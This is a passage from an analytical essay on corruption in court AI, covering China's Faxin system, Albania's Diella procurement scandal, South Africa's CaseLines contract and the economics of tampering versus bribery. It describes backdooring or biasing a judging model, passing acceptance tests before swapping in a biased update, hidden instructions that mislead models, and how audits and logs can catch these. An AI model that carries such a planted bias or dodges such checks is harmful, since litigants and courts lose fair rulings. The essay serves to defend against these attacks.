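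Newer research puts more weight on control. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes Faxin 2.0, a national system that the Supreme People's Court launched in 2020. It shows the judge similar past cases and the usual range of outcomes. If the judge's draft departs materially from its recommendation, it issues a warning, records it under the judge's name and may trigger a review. It also logs whether the judge accepts or overrides each recommendation, and these records are used in performance evaluations. The paper concludes that following the AI may simply be a sensible career move.

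Whoever controls the database of past cases can influence judges across China. Lim and Akdemir report that officials screen it to remove errors, anomalies and politically sensitive content. If they removed most of the cases in which builders had beaten state-owned hotels, a judge who ruled for a builder would look abnormal. Later rulings for the hotels would then enter the database and strengthen the pattern. Ferrari and colleagues call for more attention to the cases missing from China's public records, because the AI's recommendations depend on those records.

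Warnings about unusual rulings are also a blunt tool against bribery. Suppose a province issues 10,000 rulings a year and litigants have bought 100 of them. If the system flags 80% of the bought rulings and only 5% of the honest ones, the result is:

| | Rulings | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | 100 | 80 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 495 |
| All | 10,000 | 575 |

About six of every seven warnings would go to honest judges, who would learn to avoid unusual rulings even when the facts were unusual. Corrupt judges could adapt more easily. If the usual sentence for an offence is three to five years, a corrupt judge can sell the three-year sentence without setting off a warning.

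Nobody knows how much either effect matters in practice. Papagianneas relied on the courts' own reports about projects they were proud of, and he says these cannot show how the software has changed judges' behaviour. In one report, the high court of Jiangxi province admits that some local courts barely used its platform. Ferrari and colleagues cite research that found courts used System 206, Shanghai's AI assistant for criminal cases, mostly for simple, common ones.

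The two views of smart courts are compatible, because the same log can expose both a vice-president who helps a hotel company and a judge who defies a ministry. The software probably makes local judges and court leaders harder to bribe. It also gives more power to the people who define what counts as a sensitive case and select the past rulings, which makes them more attractive targets for a large company or a powerful official.

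Letting the parties see the log would be a check on those people. Lim and Akdemir point out that in Britain, the United States and Australia, transparency mainly helps the parties to challenge a decision, whereas in China it mainly helps superiors to monitor the judge. Chinese litigants see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms behind it. If a judge had drafted a ruling for the plasterer, received a warning and then ruled for the hotel, the plasterer would have good grounds for an appeal but would never learn of the draft or the warning.

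## Corruption in buying and maintaining court AI

When a court buys AI to draft rulings or supervise judges, officials and vendors can abuse the purchase for money, for example by overcharging the court and sharing the profit. They can also abuse it to influence decisions, by choosing or adjusting a system so that it favours someone. Either abuse can occur without the other, since a court may overpay for a system that rules fairly or get a seemingly low price on a biased one.

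Suppose a judiciary wants an AI to draft rulings, and an honest vendor would charge €8 million for five years. A dishonest vendor charges €10 million and bribes the official in charge of the purchase with €500,000. The public pays €2 million more than it needed to, but a plasterer suing a hotel may still get the correct ruling.

The hotel chain could instead secretly pay a vendor €1 million to bid only €7 million and let the chain pick some of the training examples. An auditor looking for inflated prices would find none. If the resulting bias won the chain five more disputes in every hundred, worth €600,000 a year at one court in the earlier example, the chain would recover the €1 million in 20 months.

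### The steps of a purchase

A corrupt official or vendor could gain something at every step:

| Step | Money from the contract | Influence over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the need | Ordering a bigger system than the court can use | Choosing which kinds of case the AI handles |
| Writing the specification | Requirements that only one vendor meets | Leaving out logs and access to training data |
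| Tender | Fake competition, leaked bids | Picking a vendor that a litigant or ministry controls |
| Acceptance test | Approving a product that does not work | Leaving out the cases in which the AI is biased |
| Maintenance | Invoices for work nobody does | Changing the AI after it has passed its tests |
| Renewal | Overcharging a court that cannot leave | Rewarding a vendor whose AI pleases the ministry |

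An official who expects a share of the price can order software for criminal, civil and family cases even when only small claims have a backlog. A ministry that wants influence would care more about which cases the AI gets. It could automate appeals against its own benefit decisions, where it is always the defendant, and leave disputes between companies to human judges.

The specification, the list of what the product must do, can decide who wins the contract before anyone bids. A requirement that the vendor has already served three courts in the country may exclude everyone except the present supplier. The specification also determines whether the court will see the training data and whether the system will record every change to its prompt. Omitting these two requirements makes the product cheaper, so an official who wants to hide later tampering can claim to be saving money.

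Government purchasing rules can also shape a model's views, but those rules are public. A line missing from a technical specification attracts much less attention.

### Diella and the agency that built it

Albania has tried to use AI against corruption in government purchasing. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced Diella, an AI minister for public procurement, and promised tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

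Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, according to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025). Diella is not a judge, and it has done little of a minister's work.

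Jakes reported for the *New York Times* in early 2026 that in practice Diella helps people apply for public services online (*Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*). She wrote that it would soon be able to summarise bids and assess which company was best qualified. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that by August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

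The argument for Diella is the same as the one for AI judges. In an official video, the avatar says it has no ambitions or personal interests. But in December 2025, prosecutors accused the people who ran AKSHI, director Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Both were placed under house arrest.

The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined price ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek (€59 million), according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The ceiling is the most the state could have paid for the contracts, not the amount allegedly stolen. Prosecutors allege that officials chose the winners in advance and steered millions of euros to companies connected to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. The accusations against Agasi include money laundering, violence against competitors and unlawfully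 detaining someone. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court overturned part of that decision.

None of these allegations has been proved. In mid-August, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the suspects but not yet indicted any of them. On October 12, Karçanaj was still under investigation but only had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. In December, an appeal court ordered the release of Agasi's cousin, who is accused of removing expensive wine from a cellar, according to *Apeli i Posaçëm revokon “Arrestin në burg” për Enio Agasin* (2026).

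The accusations concern money, and nobody appears to have alleged that anyone altered Diella's outputs. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Jakes asks whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. AKSHI's control over Diella makes this a reasonable worry, but the arrests are not evidence that it happened.

A vendor that wins a contract corruptly for the money may also gain influence it can sell later. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025) reports that investigators visiting the office of Agasi's company found programmers working on a case registry for the state police. The programmers said they worked for Beqiraj's company. The article does not suggest that they altered any records. But police files become evidence in criminal trials, so access to them could be worth much more than the profit on the software.

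### What an AI minister would have missed

According to prosecutors and journalists, most of the problems with AKSHI's tenders arose before anyone compared the bids. Officials set a tender's price ceiling by asking several companies what the work would cost and averaging the answers. The same companies could then bid for the work.

Basing a price ceiling on suppliers' own estimates is a bad idea. If three companies could each do a job for €2 million but give estimates of €5 million, €6 million and €7 million, the ceiling is €6 million. When one of them wins with a bid of €5.9 million, the official record shows that the state saved €100,000.

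Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, made almost €11 million in profit on nearly €18 million of revenue in 2024. A margin of about 60% fits the allegation of inflated prices but does not prove it, because software can be very profitable once it is written.

Prosecutors also allege that officials demanded security clearances for work that involved no secrets, which excluded companies without them. One such tender was for the civil aviation authority. Gerond Meçe, a businessman whose employees lacked clearances, kept offering competitive prices and appealing the results. In August 2025, according to the prosecution, men posing as investigators kidnapped him and forced him to drop his appeals.

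An honest AI that compared the bids would have rejected Meçe's company for the missing clearances, just as a corrupt official would. If someone had asked it to check and given it reliable prices, it could have detected that the ceiling was far above normal prices, or that an ordinary job did not need a clearance. It could not have determined why Meçe withdrew.

Diella may be more useful against small bribes. Jakes reports that it replaced a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments, though she says nobody can measure how much corruption it has prevented. She cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. Their assessment is hard to reconcile with her report that Diella could not yet summarise bids.

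The evidence is better on ordinary electronic procurement, in which companies get tender documents and submit bids online. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) studied public works in India and Indonesia, where regions adopted electronic procurement at different times. It found no evidence that electronic procurement lowered prices. But roads in India got better, projects in Indonesia had fewer delays, and the winning companies came from outside the region more often.

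This suggests that online bidding weakened local favouritism, since outside companies no longer needed a local official's help to take part. The researchers measured roads and delays rather than bribes, so they could not say how much corruption fell. A court buying AI should probably still use electronic tenders because they make it easier for unfamiliar vendors to compete, though they will do little good if only one vendor can meet the specification.

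### Passing the acceptance test

Before paying, the court should check that the product works. Suppose the contract requires the AI to agree with a panel of judges in 90% of 500 test cases, and it agrees in only 82%. If an official leaks half the cases, the vendor can train the AI until it agrees with the panel on all 250 of them. It will still agree on about 205 of the other 250, for a score of 91%, and the court will pay for a product that should have failed.

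Someone who wants influence has an easier task. If only 20 of the 500 cases involve hotels, a bias of 5 points towards hotels would change one result on average. The official only has to choose a test set with few hotel cases, which he can defend by pointing out that most of the court's work has nothing to do with hotels. He doesn't have to leak anything or approve a bad product.

A vendor could also pass the test with a fair model, then install a biased one a month later and call it a routine update. Few courts would hold a new tender for an update, and many might not repeat the test.

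### The South African maintenance contract

Corruption can be easier in maintenance than in the original sale, because outsiders can't readily tell how much work anyone is doing. South Africa has had a scandal over a maintenance contract involving CaseLines, which is a platform for storing and sharing court evidence, not an AI judge.

In December 2021 the Office of the Chief Justice, which helps to run South Africa's higher courts, awarded the multinational Thomson Reuters a contract worth R225 million (about $14 million at the time). Thomson Reuters had to subcontract at least 30% of the services to a small South African company. In May 2022 it named the company it had chosen for support and maintenance, and the office noticed that all three of that company's directors were office employees, according to BusinessLIVE's *Chief justice office’s ‘veil of secrecy’ over R225m IT contract frustrates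 MPs* (2022). The three had declared no interest in Thomson Reuters or the process.

The office's chief financial officer, spokesman and director of case management left on May 31 and started work as Thomson Reuters' local partners the next day, the Sunday Times (2022) reported. They stood to earn at least R67.5 million, and the newspaper could not establish what work they would do in return.

Thomson Reuters and the three former officials denied wrongdoing (Mungadze, 2022). The company put the subcontractor's work on hold, according to Daily Maverick's *ET TU, CJ OFFICE?*. In September the company said it had not paid the former officials and asked the office to hold a new, open tender, according to SowetanLIVE's *Thomson Reuters calls for retendering of R225m IT contract* (2022).

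Mungadze (2022) reports in *Dodgy R225m IT tender weighs down justice office audit* that the contract also contributed to the office's first negative audit. In November 2023 the three appeared in court on corruption charges. Politicsweb's *Three former senior managers of the Office of the Chief Justice Office* (2023) reports that prosecutors accused them of illegally using their positions to negotiate and award the contract, and that the former financial chief had chaired the committee that adjudicated the bids.

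The office later asked the High Court to review the office's own tender, with a hearing due on May 27, 2025 (Venter, 2025, *Tender for the court online system is currently under review*). The court found the procurement unlawful and unconstitutional, according to Joburg ETC's *Gauteng High Court Scraps Tender Tied to Ex-Justice Officials in CaseLines Deal*. A ruling against the purchase does not establish that the three committed a crime.

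The alleged motive was again money, and the charges concern the contract rather than any altered evidence. The software seems to have been useful. Daily Maverick called it a boon to the judiciary in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, and noted that courts in Britain had used it successfully. A corrupt purchase can therefore still get a court good software, which makes the corruption harder to notice.

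A similar subcontract for an AI judge could also be valuable to litigants. Support staff often need access to the running system, and some may be able to edit its prompt or install a new version. The hotel chain might be able to buy a small maintenance company hired by the vendor instead of corrupting the vendor itself. A court should therefore approve everyone with that access by name, including subcontractors' employees, and know who owns the companies they work for.

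### When the court can't leave

By the time a contract ends, replacing the vendor may cost more than overpaying it. The court would have to move its files, connect a new system, retrain its staff and test another model. Suppose this costs €3 million, and a rival offers a three-year contract at €2 million a year. Switching would cost the court €9 million in total, so the present vendor can charge up to €3 million a year, 50% more than its rival, before switching would save the court money.

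The vendor can collect that extra €1 million a year without anyone paying a bribe at renewal if, years earlier, an official accepted a file format that only this vendor can read. Secret code makes the problem worse, because a court that can't see how the system works can't tell a competitor what needs replacing.

Courts that depend on a private company can also lose access to their records. In August 2026, South Africa's justice minister made a surprise visit to an office of the Master of the High Court in Pretoria. Staff told her that a private company had denied them access to records it was storing and digitising, according to SAnews' *Justice Minister refers courts digitisation project to SIU, Hawks* (2026). The project also served several kinds of court in three provinces. She asked investigators to find out how a company had gained such control over state records. The contract was worth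 R415 million, according to Thorne's *Justice minister refers R415-million IT contract to SIU and Hawks* (2026).

This is the government's account, and a company might withhold records for an ordinary reason such as an unpaid bill. Either way, the company could stop a public office from working. A vendor with that much power over a court's AI could refuse an audit or insist on an update the judges did not want.

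Dependence on the vendor also helps judicial independence in one way, because a minister who can't afford to replace the vendor can't easily threaten to cancel its contract over an unwelcome ruling. But this protects the vendor more than the court, and the vendor could give up the protection if the minister offered it something better.

Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes a different kind of lock-in. She argues that turning legal rules into algorithms makes them more permanent, so law that judges would normally develop case by case may stagnate.

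Dependence on a vendor could make this worse. After five years in one court, a model would have drafted thousands of rulings, and a rival's model might disagree with many of them. The present vendor could then argue that switching would make the law inconsistent. If its model had favoured hotels, the vendor would be using legal consistency to defend that bias.

The damage also grows with the number of courts a contract covers. If 20 courts bought their AI separately, the hotel chain would have to corrupt up to 20 vendors or purchases to influence them all, but with one national contract it would need to corrupt only one vendor. However, a national buyer can afford lawyers and engineers to examine what it is buying, and a county court usually can't. A sensible compromise might be to pay for testing centrally and let the courts choose among several approved vendors.

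### Letting the judiciary run the tests

The judiciary could run its own test environment, a separate set of servers where its staff test every model and update before any court uses it. They could give competing products the same closed cases with the names changed. They could also rerun cases with the parties swapped to look for favouritism, and keep the previous version ready in case an update fails.

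Leaks would be much less of a problem if staff drew the test cases at random after the vendor had handed over the finished model, because officials would have nothing to leak beforehand. Staff would also have to include enough cases involving each frequent litigant, since a purely random sample might contain almost no cases involving hotels.

A shared test environment should also make it cheaper to change vendors, since every product would have to accept files in the same format. If the cost of switching in the earlier example fell from €3 million to €600,000, the court would save money by leaving once the present vendor charged more than €2.2 million a year.

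The testers would also become targets for corruption. But a tester with no say in awarding the contract can't sell it, and the hotel chain would have to corrupt both the vendor and the tester to get a biased model into use. A university could make this harder by repeating some of the tests on the same model.

Putting judges' own staff in charge does not guarantee honesty. The three accused South Africans worked in the chief justice's office, and AKSHI, which developed Diella itself, was a state agency. Building a system in-house removes the vendor's profit from the main contract, but the builders still buy servers, cloud services and outside help, and they control the result.

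The judiciary would also need the power to refuse a model that failed its tests. Otherwise, a ministry that holds the contract could install an update over the judges' objections, even if their tests had found faults in it.

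## What corruption would cost, and whether it would be caught and punished

Judges with the power to refuse a faulty model must first notice the fault. Anyone thinking of corrupting a court's AI would weigh the cost of tampering and the chance that judges would notice against the number of cases the tampering could win.

Volokh thinks hacking an AI judge would be worth much more than bribing a human one, because a single program will hear far more cases. If it clearly outperforms its rivals, it might hear every case in a jurisdiction. A rogue designer could also build a backdoor and sell access to it. Using several programs would spread the risk, but Volokh points out that one of them might still decide a large share of the cases.

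Many human judges can also be compromised at once. Volokh mentions threats that frighten much of a judiciary, and he cites a book by an undercover agent in Operation Greylord, who claims that half the judges in Chicago's court system would sell rulings or give in to pressure. But litigants there had to keep paying, and each payment risked creating another witness, whereas someone who has tampered with a model pays only once.

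### Paying for each case or paying once

A litigant who cares only about money will bribe a judge if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

G > b + qF

Here G is what the litigant gains from the corrupt ruling, b is the bribe, q is the chance that investigators catch him, and F is the penalty, with any prison time converted into money. In an invented example, the ruling is worth $50,000, the bribe is $20,000, the chance of detection is 2% and the penalty is $500,000. The expected penalty is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, so the litigant makes $20,000 on average.

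Tampering with a shared model costs a lumpsum, C, and then yields G in every case the tampering wins, until one of those decisions exposes the scheme. Call the chance that any one corrupted decision does so h. A die shows a six once in six rolls on average, and in the same way a scheme with a 1 in 100 chance of exposure per decision lasts 100 decisions on average. The total gain is therefore G divided by h, and tampering pays if:

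G/h > C + F

The table keeps the same invented gain and penalty and changes only the cost of tampering:

| Target | Cost of tampering | Decisions needed to break even | Tampering pays if exposure is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small vendor's model, through one engineer | $200,000 | 14 | 1 decision in 14 |
| One well-protected model | $5 million | 110 | 1 in 110 |
| Two well-protected models | $10 million | 210 | 1 in 210 |

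Harsher penalties would do much more against bribery than against tampering. If the penalty tripled to $1.5 million, the bribe would no longer earn anything, but tampering with a well-protected model would still become profitable after 130 decisions instead of 110. If only one corrupted decision in 1,000 exposed the scheme, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million to deter it. The threat of prison might also help, because engineers who feared it would demand more money, which would raise C.

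Raising the chance of exposure works better. If a court raised it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an average profit of $44.5 million would become an average loss of $500,000.

This example depends on numbers that nobody has measured, including the 2% for human judges. One Greylord judge took more than 2,500 small bribes before prosecutors charged him, which suggests a rate far below 2% in his courtroom. If so, human corruption is less risky than in this example, and the AI judge has a lower standard to meet.

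### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes an unlimited number of cases. With only 100 cases worth corrupting, someone who spent $5 million could at best recover the money, even if nobody noticed. With 200 cases, tampering is profitable only if fewer than about 1 in 140 decisions leads to exposure.

The size of the contract therefore matters. In the earlier example, a small tilt won the hotel chain 20 extra disputes a year at one court. At that rate the chain would need five and a half years to reach 110 decisions, and by then the court would probably have replaced the model. If 20 similar courts shared the model, the chain would reach 110 in a little over three months.

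The formula also assumes that exposure ends the scheme but lets the culprit keep what he has already won. A court could take most of that back by reopening every tainted ruling, which would probably deter tampering more than a longer sentence would. But this would be slow and expensive, and the court would have to work out which rulings the tampering had changed. Moldova let the rulings from its rigged case assignments stand even after someone proved the cheating, if the council member who spoke to Rață was right.

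The formula fits governments and owners poorly. A company that controls the system prompt can edit it almost for free, and if the edit is legal, there is no penalty. When C and F are both close to zero, tampering is worthwhile no matter how likely exposure is, unless exposure would make the owner lose customers or the government lose votes.

### What it takes to expose a corrupted ruling

A corrupted ruling exposes the scheme only if somebody checks it, recognises that it is wrong, and suspects tampering rather than an honest mistake. Suppose auditors read 2% of rulings, recognise half of the corrupted ones they read, and investigate one in ten of those as possible tampering. They would then investigate 1 corrupted ruling in 1,000, and the hotel chain would make a fortune. If they investigated every wrong ruling they found, the figure would be 1 in 100, enough to make tampering with the $5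 million model unprofitable.

The cheapest improvement is for courts to collect all of an AI judge's wrong rulings in one place and check whether they favour the same party, instead of treating each mistake as a separate accident.

Technical checks can help at every step, but each one has a blind spot:

| Check | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Secret edits to the prompt, repeated runs | A bias already in the approved model |
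| Rerunning a case | A ruling that someone altered after the AI wrote it | A bias that reappears in the rerun |
| Fingerprints | Swapped or edited weights | Tampering before the court approved the model |
| Sealed test cases | A general tilt, an update that shifts rulings | A backdoor whose cue is not in the tests |
| A second developer's model | Tampering with only one model | Weaknesses that both models share |

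A log should record every run, the model version, the prompt, and anyone who changed them. The software can protect the log by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. An engineer who later altered one entry would have to rewrite every entry after it, and a copy held outside the court would reveal the change. In Georgia, though, the department that supervised case assignment could not properly analyse its logs, so a court also needs to employ someone who can.

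To rerun an old case exactly, the court must have stored the model, the prompt, the legal documents the model consulted and the random numbers used to generate the ruling. With all of these, the rerun should produce nearly the same text. If it reverses the outcome instead, someone probably interfered with the original ruling. The court can rerun cases for years if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers. With a commercial model, it can do so only until the developer retires that version.

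A nightly comparison of fingerprints could cover the system prompt and the store of legal documents as well as the weights. The prompt and documents are easier to tamper with than the weights.

Sealed test cases are cases that the vendor has never seen. The court could change the names in them and mix them with real cases so that nothing marks them as tests. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) argues for a test environment that the judiciary controls. This would suit sealed cases, because sending them to a vendor's servers would show the vendor what the tests look like. A good result should still reassure a court only a little, since audits have missed loyalties that researchers planted.

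Volokh compares these checks to the inspection of slot machines, where regulators read the code to look for backdoors. He doubts that this would work as well for AI judges, because nobody can simply read their weights. He also considers letting anyone download the AI judge and test it. An advocacy group could then look for racial bias without the government's permission, but a rich litigant could use the same access to tailor his briefs, as some now do with mock juries. A court could get most of the benefit by letting outside groups run a limited number of tests on its own servers and recording what they asked.

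### Panels of models from different developers

If three models from different developers decided each case by majority, a briber would have to corrupt two of them. In the example, this raises the break-even point from 110 decisions to 210. It should also raise the chance of exposure, because insiders at two companies would know about the scheme.

A panel might also reduce honest mistakes. If each of three models is wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. But research from 2025 and 2026 shows that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

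*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On that test, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 points. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so models' mistakes may become more alike as AI improves.

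The results look similar for law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

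Other tasks show the same pattern:

- **Grading short texts:** nine AI graders from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).
- **Forecasting:** the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
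- **Writing software:** voting among programs that AI had written brought less than half the improvement that unrelated errors would have allowed, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found. Mixing models still helped more than reusing one.
- **Hard questions:** 15 leading models all failed together on about 3% of questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that this was far more often than the similarity between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per developer.

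Buying AI models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it checked, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two sizes of Qwen did. The checkers that helped most were those whose errors differed most from the original model's. The experiment covered only six set-ups, but it suggests that a court should measure how much its models' errors differ on its own cases before relying on them to correct one another.

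None of these studies involved tampering, and the tendency of models to make similar mistakes may make tampering easier to spot. If two models that have not been tampered with usually agree, even when they are wrong, a corrupted model will stand out.

Suppose a court has two models decide the same 1,000 cases. They would agree on 90% of them without tampering, but someone has corrupted one model to flip 20 rulings. In 18 of those 20 cases, the models would otherwise have agreed, so the flip creates a disagreement. A judge who read all of the roughly 116 cases where the models disagreed would see 18 of the 20 corrupted rulings. A random sample of 116 cases would contain about two.

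If, as assumed earlier, a reader recognises half of the corrupted rulings and investigates a tenth of those, the chance of exposure per decision rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 22. That would be more than enough to protect the $5 million model, but not quite enough to protect the small vendor's model, which is profitable to corrupt unless the chance is at least 1 in 14.

A panel of models gives much less protection against tricks that work on every model. If a misleading argument or hidden instruction works on one model, it may also work on similar models, and the litigant doesn't have to corrupt any of them. Someone who has tampered with a model could also limit the effect to close cases, in which models that haven't been tampered with often disagree anyway.

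Two vendors may also be selling versions of the same model without saying so. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A court could run this comparison before signing a contract with a second vendor.

### Human reviewers

Most rules for court AI rely on a human to make the final decision. Volokh expects human judges to catch some, but not all, of the tampering in AI drafts. In theory, a judge who recognised and reported just 1 corrupted draft in 100 would make the $5 million scheme unprofitable.

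Even that may be optimistic. If 98 of every 100 drafts are right, a judge who reads them all closely will usually find no errors and will be tempted to skim. Tampering would also probably occur mainly in close cases, where a competent draft can make either result look reasonable. A judge who found such a draft unconvincing would probably correct it without suspecting a crime.

Volokh proposes judging AI by how persuasive its opinions are, and letting it decide cases once human judges consistently adopt its drafts. But if someone has planted a bias in a model that writes well, judges may adopt its drafts too. A court can't tell from a high adoption rate alone whether the drafts are good or the judges have stopped checking.

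A court could test whether judges catch errors in the drafts they review by occasionally slipping in a draft with a known error. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, with fake images of weapons. Judges may find the test insulting, and the court would have to make sure that no planted error reached a real litigant. But without such a test, nobody knows how much protection the judges' review provides.

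A human who makes the final decision can also take bribes. The hotel company could pay the judge $20,000 to overrule an honest draft that favours the plasterer, and the AI would not have prevented the bribe. The judge could even extort the plasterer by telling him that he is about to win and must pay to keep it that way.

An uncorrupted draft makes a bribe riskier to take, because the judge has to depart from the draft and the log records that he did. In the example, the bribe is no longer worth taking once the chance of detection reaches 6%. But honest judges may also become afraid to depart from the draft, as may be happening in China.

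A gentler approach is to send the case to a second, randomly chosen judge whenever the first disagrees with the AI. If each judge wants $20,000 and paying two of them doubles the chance of detection to 4%, the corrupt ruling costs $60,000 on average and brings in only $50,000. No judge needs to fear punishment for an honest disagreement. This would still miss a bad draft that a bribed or careless judge approves, so the court should also send a second judge a few cases in which the first agreed with the AI.

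### Whether bribery law covers the vendor's engineer

Paying a judge for a ruling is a crime practically everywhere. Paying an engineer to bias an AI judge's software may not count as the same crime, because the engineer is not a judge and may work for a private company. The United Nations Convention against Corruption requires countries to outlaw the bribery of people who perform a public function, but lets each country define who those people are. It requires countries only to consider outlawing bribery between private parties.

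Whether bribery law covers an engineer who works on an AI judge therefore depends on the country. Britain's Bribery Act covers private employees as well as officials, so an engineer who took money to betray a duty of impartiality or trust would very likely fall under it. American federal bribery law mainly covers federal officials, but it also covers people acting on the government's behalf. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to managers of a private non-profit organisation that distributed federal money. A prosecutor could argue that an engineer who maintains a federal court's AI holds a similar position of public trust, though courts don't seem to have tested this.

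The argument is harder to make for people further from the court. An engineer at the company that trained the original model may not know that any court uses it. If the hotel company pays the vendor's owner, he hasn't betrayed an employer, so a law that covers only disloyal employees would not apply. Someone who plants text on the web pays no one. Prosecutors would then have to use laws against fraud or computer crime, which may carry lower penalties.

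A legislature could close much of this gap by treating anyone with the power to change a court's AI as a public official under bribery law. It could also make tampering a crime whether or not it changed a ruling, much as the judge in Pará punished the use of hidden text that had made no difference.

### The judge who allegedly let AI decide

In August 2026, in *Phillips v. Parlade*, an American federal court considered whether a litigant could sue a state judge for allegedly issuing a ruling written by AI without any human thought. The litigant argued that judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their rulings, should not apply because the judge had not really judged the case.

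Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on August 12. She reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the state judge was immune even if the accusation was true. Volokh notes in a post at Reason that the litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

The decision concerns only lawsuits for damages and doesn't endorse letting AI decide cases. Judicial immunity in America has never protected judges from prosecution for bribery, and it doesn't protect the people who bribe them either. In *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit against private parties accused of corruptly conspiring with a judge, although the judge himself was immune. A plasterer could probably use the same reasoning against a hotel company that had corrupted the court's AI.

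Whether he could sue the vendor is less clear. Immunity sometimes extends to people who help a judge decide, such as law clerks. The Supreme Court refused it to court reporters in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), because they record what others say and make no judicial decisions. A vendor whose AI drafts rulings might argue that it is more like a clerk than a court reporter. If courts accepted that argument, a vendor would gain more protection as its product took over more of the judge's work.

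### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Vendors must therefore manage risks, control the quality of training data, and protect the system against attacks, including data poisoning where relevant. They must also design the system to keep logs and to let humans oversee it.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Council gave the postponement its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the technical standards, which tell vendors how to comply, are late. By October, the standards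 bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties stay the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that is a mistake. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay lets vendors sell drafting tools to courts for another year without meeting these requirements, unless national law or the contract requires otherwise.

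The Act will also leave gaps once it applies. Vendors of court AI will generally assess their own products, with no outside check beforehand. Tools that only do preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk rules, and a vendor might claim this exemption for a program that summarises case files, even though a biased summary can decide a case. The Act requires vendors and courts to keep logs for at least six months, but a small bias in favour of hotels could take years of rulings to detect. Courts should keep the logs at least until every appeal is over, and preferably much longer.

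### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment on June 3, would forbid any court to reach a judgment by AI alone. They would also ban AI predictions about whether someone will reoffend, deserves bail or is telling the truth, and no authority could relax these bans.

The draft covers vendors in much more detail than the AI Act does. Vendor contracts would have to give court staff the right to inspect the system and its data, require full documentation of the training data, and forbid retraining on court data without written approval from a committee of judges. Each court would keep a register of its AI systems, vendors, audits and incidents. Courts would also have to share what they learn from incidents, which could help them recognise a pattern of errors that looks accidental in any single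 court.

Audits would take place in-house at least once a year, and courts could not share code or data with outsiders for an audit elsewhere. This would protect confidential files, but it would also stop a university from repeating a vendor's fine-tuning in its own laboratory, one of the better ways to find a planted bias. The wording may allow outside experts to work on court premises, and the final version should make this clear.

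The draft's test of whether an AI system can explain itself is weak. It requires an understandable account of how the system reached its result but doesn't require the account to be true, and any modern language model can produce such an account for any result.

Only the judge or official who made a decision with AI's help would be responsible for it, and he could not blame the software for an obvious error. This gives judges a good reason to check the AI's drafts, but it also puts the blame on someone who may have no way to discover that an engineer tampered with the model. The contracts would make vendors liable for harm, but the draft creates no crime of tampering and doesn't mention bribery. A judges' committee could suspend a system if it found that the system had broken one of the bans, but punishing the people behind it would depend on India's ordinary criminal law.

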